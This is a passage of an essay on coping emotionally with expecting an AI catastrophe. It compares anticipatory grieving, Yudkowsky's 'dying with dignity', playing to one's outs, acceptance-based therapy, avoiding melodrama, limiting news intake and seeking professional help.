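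These readers can't all be right, and grieving won't help them find out who is. But most of their estimates leave some chance of survival, and even a small chance can justify a lot of work when so much depends on it. Bloom concludes that a good person wouldn't quit now and retire to the countryside, because doom isn't certain enough. Arnold gave up a similar life because the danger was too serious to ignore. Retiring would be easier to defend if there were no danger or nothing left to do about it, but Bloom and Arnold don't believe either of those things.

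One safeguard is to decide in advance when to reconsider. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much the same as when the post appeared. Its author found it hard to say exactly what "much the same" would mean, and without a clearer test, people could argue in 2028 that they had been right whatever happened. Still, someone who gives up on a plan or on humanity could write down a date and the evidence that would change their mind.

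### Grief before a death

Arnold uses "pre-grieving" to mean grieving over a loss that has not happened and may not. Psychologists have a related term, anticipatory grief. A psychologist quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *dealing with anticipatory grief* defines it as the cognitive, behavioural and emotional symptoms people experience when they expect a loss. It usually concerns someone who is very ill or dying, including oneself, but can also concern an illness or a forced change of job.

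Bloom compares expecting doom to loving someone with a terminal illness who has an uncertain but fairly small number of years left. The illness has no known treatment, though a heroic effort might produce an experimental one. The difference is that Bloom and everyone Bloom loves have the illness too.

Grieving in advance can help people act. *can we have a new emotion* (2020), an essay that draws on memoirs of assisted suicide, observes that family members went through something like the stages of grief while the person was still alive, and could help only once they reached a kind of acceptance. The essay suggests that grief about the future could be a basis for ethical decisions, and makes a comparison with climate change.

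The comparison with AI works only up to a point. The relatives needed to accept a death in order to help bring it about, whereas someone worried about AI wants to prevent one. That person is more like a relative of a patient who might still recover and who needs the family to keep looking for a treatment. Doctors who call an illness terminal can also usually draw on what happened to earlier patients, while people predicting the outcome of superintelligent AI have no earlier cases to draw on.

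Someone who grieves before a parent's death might also hope that doing so will make the bereavement easier. Even if it does, that is no reason to grieve early for humanity, because nobody would be left after an extinction to benefit. If the catastrophe never comes, the person will have mourned something they didn't lose. So grieving early for extinction is only worthwhile if it helps in the meantime, by reducing dread or improving decisions. The case for grieving early is stronger for losses that people would survive, such as a career that AI may make obsolete.

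### The series Arnold didn't finish

In a later comment on the 2022 essay, Arnold said he still wanted to write a follow-up called "Pre Grieving in the face of uncertainty". He doesn't seem to have published it, or the rest of the series that the essay announced. The list of posts that link to *Deliberate Grieving* runs to November 2025 and includes nothing on pre-grieving. The list of posts under the name Raemon from September 2024 to March 2025 doesn't include anything on it either.

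Arnold came closest in *orient speed in the 21st century*, written in November 2025 for artists worried about AI. "Orient speed" is how quickly a person recognises that news has large consequences and changes their plans. Arnold divided this into noticing the change, working out what it implies, dealing with the emotions and making new plans. He had called the first part of grieving "orientation" in 2022, but now he treated grieving as one part of a broader skill that he also called orienting. He listed "The Art of Grieving" among subjects for future posts, but added that the existing essay was pretty good.

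One reader thought that all the other steps depend on the emotional one, because people put less effort into noticing a change if they know it will hurt. Arnold agreed, and thought *Deliberate Grieving* already covered most of what he had to say about it. He mainly added that people should stop thinking that their plans aren't supposed to change. A student who hears that AI may make their degree useless might decide that this is probably false because it would be too inconvenient, which is the same mistake the puzzle players made.

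Another of Arnold's examples offers a possible answer to the problem of pre-grieving. Someone planning a wedding hears that there is a 20 per cent chance of rain, decides that this isn't very high, and ends up in an expensive scramble when it rains. They had already lost the guarantee of good weather, and if they had accepted that, they could have arranged shelter without mourning the sunny wedding, which was still likely. Similarly, a person with a p(doom) of 20 per cent could grieve for the safe future they had taken for granted and still work to bring about a good one. Arnold doesn't draw this conclusion himself. In another post that month, he grieved over a loss that was certain, having to do some tedious paperwork.

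Readers also pointed out dangers in adapting too well. One warned that people who take pride in changing course may do it too quickly and lose the ability to persist when they need to, and recommended leaving enough room in one's plans to survive a slow reaction. Another objected that people shouldn't need this skill to survive, and that if elites are building a world that demands it, the public should choose different elites. This is an argument for fighting the change, which Arnold's post barely discusses because it treats the disruption of most industries as very likely. An illustrator who quickly accepts the end of the trade may find new work sooner, but if every illustrator does so, nobody will be left to defend the trade.

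## Other ways of coping with the expectation of an AI catastrophe

### How common the distress is

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

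The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68 per cent), followed by impostor syndrome (60), burnout (59), guilt (56) and anxiety (54). Just over half thought their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

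The survey was small and had no comparison group. People in other competitive jobs also work late and doubt themselves, so we can't tell how much of the strain comes from thinking about extinction. People who were struggling may also have been more eager to answer, while those who struggled most may already have left the field.

Only 29 per cent reported depression or hopelessness, and 22 per cent a fear of death, their own or others'. Guilt was about twice as common as either. Grieving for humanity's future may therefore not address what troubles many of these people, though some of them might grieve for something smaller, such as a tireless self that never existed but is still hard to give up. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wished she could work as hard as her values seemed to require, and asked Greenberg whether he had ever had to grieve over his own limits.

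Many people outside the field are worried too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. These figures don't show that three-quarters of Americans are deeply distressed about it. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

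### Working for better odds without expecting to win

Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022. The title was partly a joke, but the advice was serious. He thought humanity was almost certain to lose, and that people who needed to believe in success would either stop working or deceive themselves about their plans. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, a goal they could achieve. He didn't mean that they should accept death or stop regretting it.

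Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about one point, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, although the second increase in probability is about 167 times as large.

This way of counting can keep someone motivated when no project seems to move the chance of survival from zero. It also does little harm when they choose between two projects whose effects are known, because the one that raises the odds more also raises the probability more. But it is a bad guide to how much of one's life to give to the work, because when survival is very unlikely, each point gained adds so little to its probability. Yudkowsky himself didn't use it for that. He had worked hardest when the chance looked closer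 to 50 per cent, and by 2022 he was letting himself try a little less hard.

The main objection was that the phrase would sap people's motivation. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. One leading alignment researcher told Ladish that hearing Yudkowsky dismiss every plan had hurt their motivation. Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about strategy but wanted a better attitude, which he took from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come, while knowing it probably won't.

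Several readers thought the comparison with Magic was dangerous, because a player knows what is in the deck but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Someone who can think of only one way may take terrible risks for it and ruin others they never noticed. One reader expected a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership to get in each other's way. Another defended dignity as a practical test, since a person may still be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. Replying to comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish was sure only that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for Ladish, and much less sure that the alternative would suit people in general.

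The debate over how to stay motivated assumes that the odds of survival are terrible, but they may not be. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity isn't stuck with a near-zero chance of survival and that things could go many different ways, so extra effort is especially valuable now. Someone who believes this doesn't need to replace survival with another goal.

For someone who thinks survival unlikely, the best argument for dignity points may be in a footnote to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. Bloom recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success. The alignment researchers in Arnold's puzzle exercise gave their doubtful assumptions almost exactly that probability. If people need to feel that confident, a modest goal that they have a 70 per cent chance of reaching removes a reason to lie to themselves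 about their chances of reaching an ambitious one. But Bloom was working from memory, and three puzzle players are too few to establish the number.

### Making room for the feeling

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom starts with the emotion. He argues that people can tolerate almost any feeling, and that struggling to escape it often does more harm than the feeling itself. Drawing on acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, he accepts that he feels awful, but not the state of the world, which he wants to change.

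That leaves two legitimate ways to feel better: making one's beliefs truer and improving the situation. Bloom rules out comforting falsehoods, as well as distractions that make a person worse at dealing with the problem. He approves of gratitude journals, because they help people remember good things alongside the bad, but not of drugs or addictive video games, which block out the bad.

Feelings can also mislead. Bloom imagines being furious with a colleague for stealing his lunch for the third time. He might have the wrong person, or the colleague might be guilty but 80 years old with dementia, in which case anger would achieve nothing. So he recommends pausing between having a feeling and acting on it. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, his advice from 2022, applies the same caution to politics. When many people separately consider a drastic step, everyone suffers the results even if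 only the most overconfident person takes it. Bloom suspects that when nobody has tried a plan, it is usually because others saw how it could go wrong.

After making room for the feeling, a person turns to whatever is still worth having. Bloom asks whether someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand. He still enjoys good meals, music and time with his daughter, sometimes while thinking about doom, and finds that the dread is more likely to recede when he doesn't fight it.

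The weak point of Bloom's approach is how much attention he gives to the danger. He thinks nearly everyone looks at it too little, and has decided to err toward looking too much, even if that hurts him. One reader thought the guide sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep believing in a high p(doom) for as many hours of the day as possible. This reader keeps a ranked list of things to care about and doesn't let doom rise above third place, after job and family.

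An essay isn't enough to diagnose a disorder, and Bloom also recommends hobbies, rest and thinking for fun. But his reason for looking too much is poor. His excess doesn't make up for other people's neglect, because his distress doesn't make them better informed. A better reason to look again would be that it could change what he believes or does.

One clear advantage of acceptance over deliberate grieving is that it doesn't need a conclusion. Arnold's procedure works towards a moment when a loss sinks in, and that moment may never come, or may come too early, while the outcome is still open. Bloom can feel dread for ten years without having to decide whether the future is lost. But a person can also make room for sadness for a long time without asking what it is about. If the cause is a plan that stopped making sense a year ago, they will still be following that plan.

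### Deciding not to dramatise

At Arnold's request, Yudkowsky explained in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) how he stays sane as the end of the world seems to approach, though he expected the explanation to help almost nobody. First, he dislikes clichés as a novelist does, and finds a character who goes mad because the world is ending too predictable to write, so he declines to be one. Second, he thinks the end of the world is not about him. He describes someone who believed, long before it was possible, that they were about to build a human-level AI. After meeting Yudkowsky, this person began to agonise over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because he thought they had found a new way to make the story about themselves.

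The third reason is that he decides to stay sane. To explain how deciding could work, he describes a trick for getting up in the morning. He pictures himself getting out of bed a few seconds from now and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't talking himself into a false belief about what he will do. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in this situation may, in the same way, be instructing themselves to do so.

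Yudkowsky limits this claim to drama and foolish behaviour. Touching a hot stove hurts no matter what a person expects, and he allows that some suffering may be just as direct. He also thinks that a person whose trouble comes from brain chemistry will probably benefit more from medication than from clearer thinking.

Arnold explained the request in the comments. He had noticed himself drifting towards melodrama about existential risk, and various versions of Yudkowsky's advice to just not do that had helped. He still considered himself fairly dramatic by the community's standards, but had learned that he could tone it down.

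Kaj Sotala, who had brought appraisal theory into the discussion of Valentine's essay in 2015, wasn't satisfied. He was less worried about people doing things they could see were crazy than about people who no longer knew what a sane response would be. Someone who has found meaning in leaving a mark on the world will not know what to do if the world is going to end. So staying sane also requires knowing what to do. One reply suggested starting with the plan "Stay still, die quietly", which is at least better than going crazy, and replacing it as soon as something better comes to mind.

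That answers the narrow question of how to avoid making things worse, but Sotala was asking where the better plan comes from. Another commenter added that many ways of losing touch with reality are quiet, such as dismissing anyone who brings unwelcome news. The most common troubles in Greenberg's survey are quiet too. A person can answer email at midnight and feel guilty every weekend for years without doing anything dramatic.

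Deliberate grieving could fill part of the gap that Sotala pointed out. A person whose sense of purpose depended on being remembered has lost something specific, and has to work out what it was before choosing another purpose. Yudkowsky would probably be impatient with this, since he says his feelings about the end of the world matter little to him compared with the end itself. But an unexamined personal loss can distort someone's judgement about the world, as it did for the puzzle players who couldn't bear to have no plan. His advice is most useful once the grieving is complete, when retelling the story of the loss will change nothing.

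### How much fear is useful

People who take the danger seriously often feel that they ought to be terrified. Rodriguez raised this with Greenberg, who agreed that the problems are enormous but disagreed that constant fear is the right response. Fear prepares the body for drastic action, and nobody can live in that state for years without harming their health, rest and work. He borrowed a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which you have a dial that sets how much of an emotion you feel. Rodriguez had been defending her fear as proportionate, but she said at once that she would turn the dial most of the way down, though not to zero.

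The thought experiment separates how bad a danger is from how much fear helps in dealing with it. It also challenges Bloom's rule that feelings should change only when beliefs or the world do. A person's fear might fall because they slept, or stopped reading the news at night, while their p(doom) stayed the same. Bloom could allow this as long as the person became no worse at dealing with the danger, and Greenberg thinks they would become better at it.

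Greenberg explains the trouble with constant vigilance by describing a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Facing a fear usually weakens it, but this friend checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather. Greenberg thinks people who read every alarming story about AI do much the same. They are practising a ritual that keeps the fear alive, though they may think they are bravely facing the truth. He guesses that at least 97 per cent of the time, the story only reminds them of a danger they already knew. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. He gets his own news from a service that sends one story a day.

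Unlike flying, superintelligent AI may be dangerous. Rodriguez answers that checking the news doesn't make anyone safer, even when the danger is real. That seems right for most people, though someone who drafts AI legislation has to check more often than someone who studies the inside of neural networks.

Rodriguez (2026) also describes a way to deal with hopelessness that resembles deliberate grieving. She divides the possible futures into those where AI was never a serious threat, those where humanity was doomed from the start, and those where people's efforts make a difference. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed futures, lets them go, and acts as though she lives in one where she can help.

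Rodriguez assumes that some useful work exists, but not that any particular plan will work. Her approach therefore differs from the habit Yudkowsky attacked, of assuming whatever one's plan requires, though it may look similar. If nothing she does can affect survival in the doomed futures, she can ignore them when choosing a safety project. But they still matter to the rest of her life, because if she may have only ten years left whatever she does, she has a reason to spend more of them with people she loves. A person who always acts as if effort will pay off could forget this.

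Some of the survey's respondents felt less anxious after they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire didn't let them say that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg connects this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them, and then check the prediction. Patients usually enjoy the activities more than they expected, and often feel better without having decided whether life has a point. The survey can't show that AI safety work has the same effect, because people who were made miserable by the work were more likely to have left. But it does suggest that someone who has been grieving for months without improvement could try doing something small and useful before they feel ready.

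### When to get professional help

Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described patients who feel a constant, low-grade sense of emergency, compulsively monitor the news and feel unable to slow down. Over time this can lead to burnout, or to a cycle of working frantically, neglecting themselves and crashing. Other patients come to feel that nothing they do matters.

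None of these essays can replace treatment for someone who can no longer function, has panic attacks, or stays depressed for a long time. Anyone who might harm themselves needs help immediately. One of Bloom's readers was 35 when an illness and a run of AI news made death seem real for the first time, and had panic attacks for months afterward. A better slogan would do little for a person in that condition, and examining a loss in detail could easily become another way to dwell on it.

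Bloom recommends exposure and response prevention for people who can think of nothing but doom. Patients face the thought that frightens them and refrain from whatever they normally do to relieve the fear, such as checking the news or working through the arguments again. Greenberg's friend skips this second part when he flies. The reader who saw signs of obsession in Bloom's guide suggested spending a few minutes privately entertaining the idea that p(doom) is close to zero, an exposure that people on LessWrong might find harder than imagining extinction. A therapist might start with an easier fear, such as spiders.

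The choice of therapist matters because a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy can backfire. In this exercise, a patient who fears, for example, that a friend dislikes them weighs the evidence for and against, and often feels better. Greenberg warns that a patient who has studied AI risk for years has already done this and concluded that the danger is real, so repeating the exercise doesn't help. Someone who mainly took their p(doom) from other people might still benefit. A therapist can treat either patient's panic, sleeplessness or compulsive checking without first agreeing with them about AI.

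### The approaches compared

A person can combine these approaches, as Arnold does when he grieves for a loss and also tries to be less melodramatic about it.

| Approach | What it mainly changes | When it suits | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate grieving | Belief, then emotion | A particular hope or plan is gone and you still act as if it weren't | You mourn something that people could still save, or go over the same loss without learning anything |
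| Dying with dignity | Action, through a more modest goal | You think success very unlikely and can't work without a goal you can reach | You stop looking for ways to succeed |
| Playing to your outs | Attention and action | The odds are bad but you can find real chances to improve them | You take reckless risks for the only chance you can think of |
| Accepting the feeling | Your response to emotion | The danger is real, uncertain and likely to last for years | You keep returning to the dread as a duty |
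| Deciding not to dramatise | Attention and action | You already know what to do and are making a scene instead | You look calm but ignore bad news or have no plan |
| Limiting the news and starting concrete work | Attention and action | You are always on alert, or feel helpless | You use work to avoid asking whether it helps, or can't stop |
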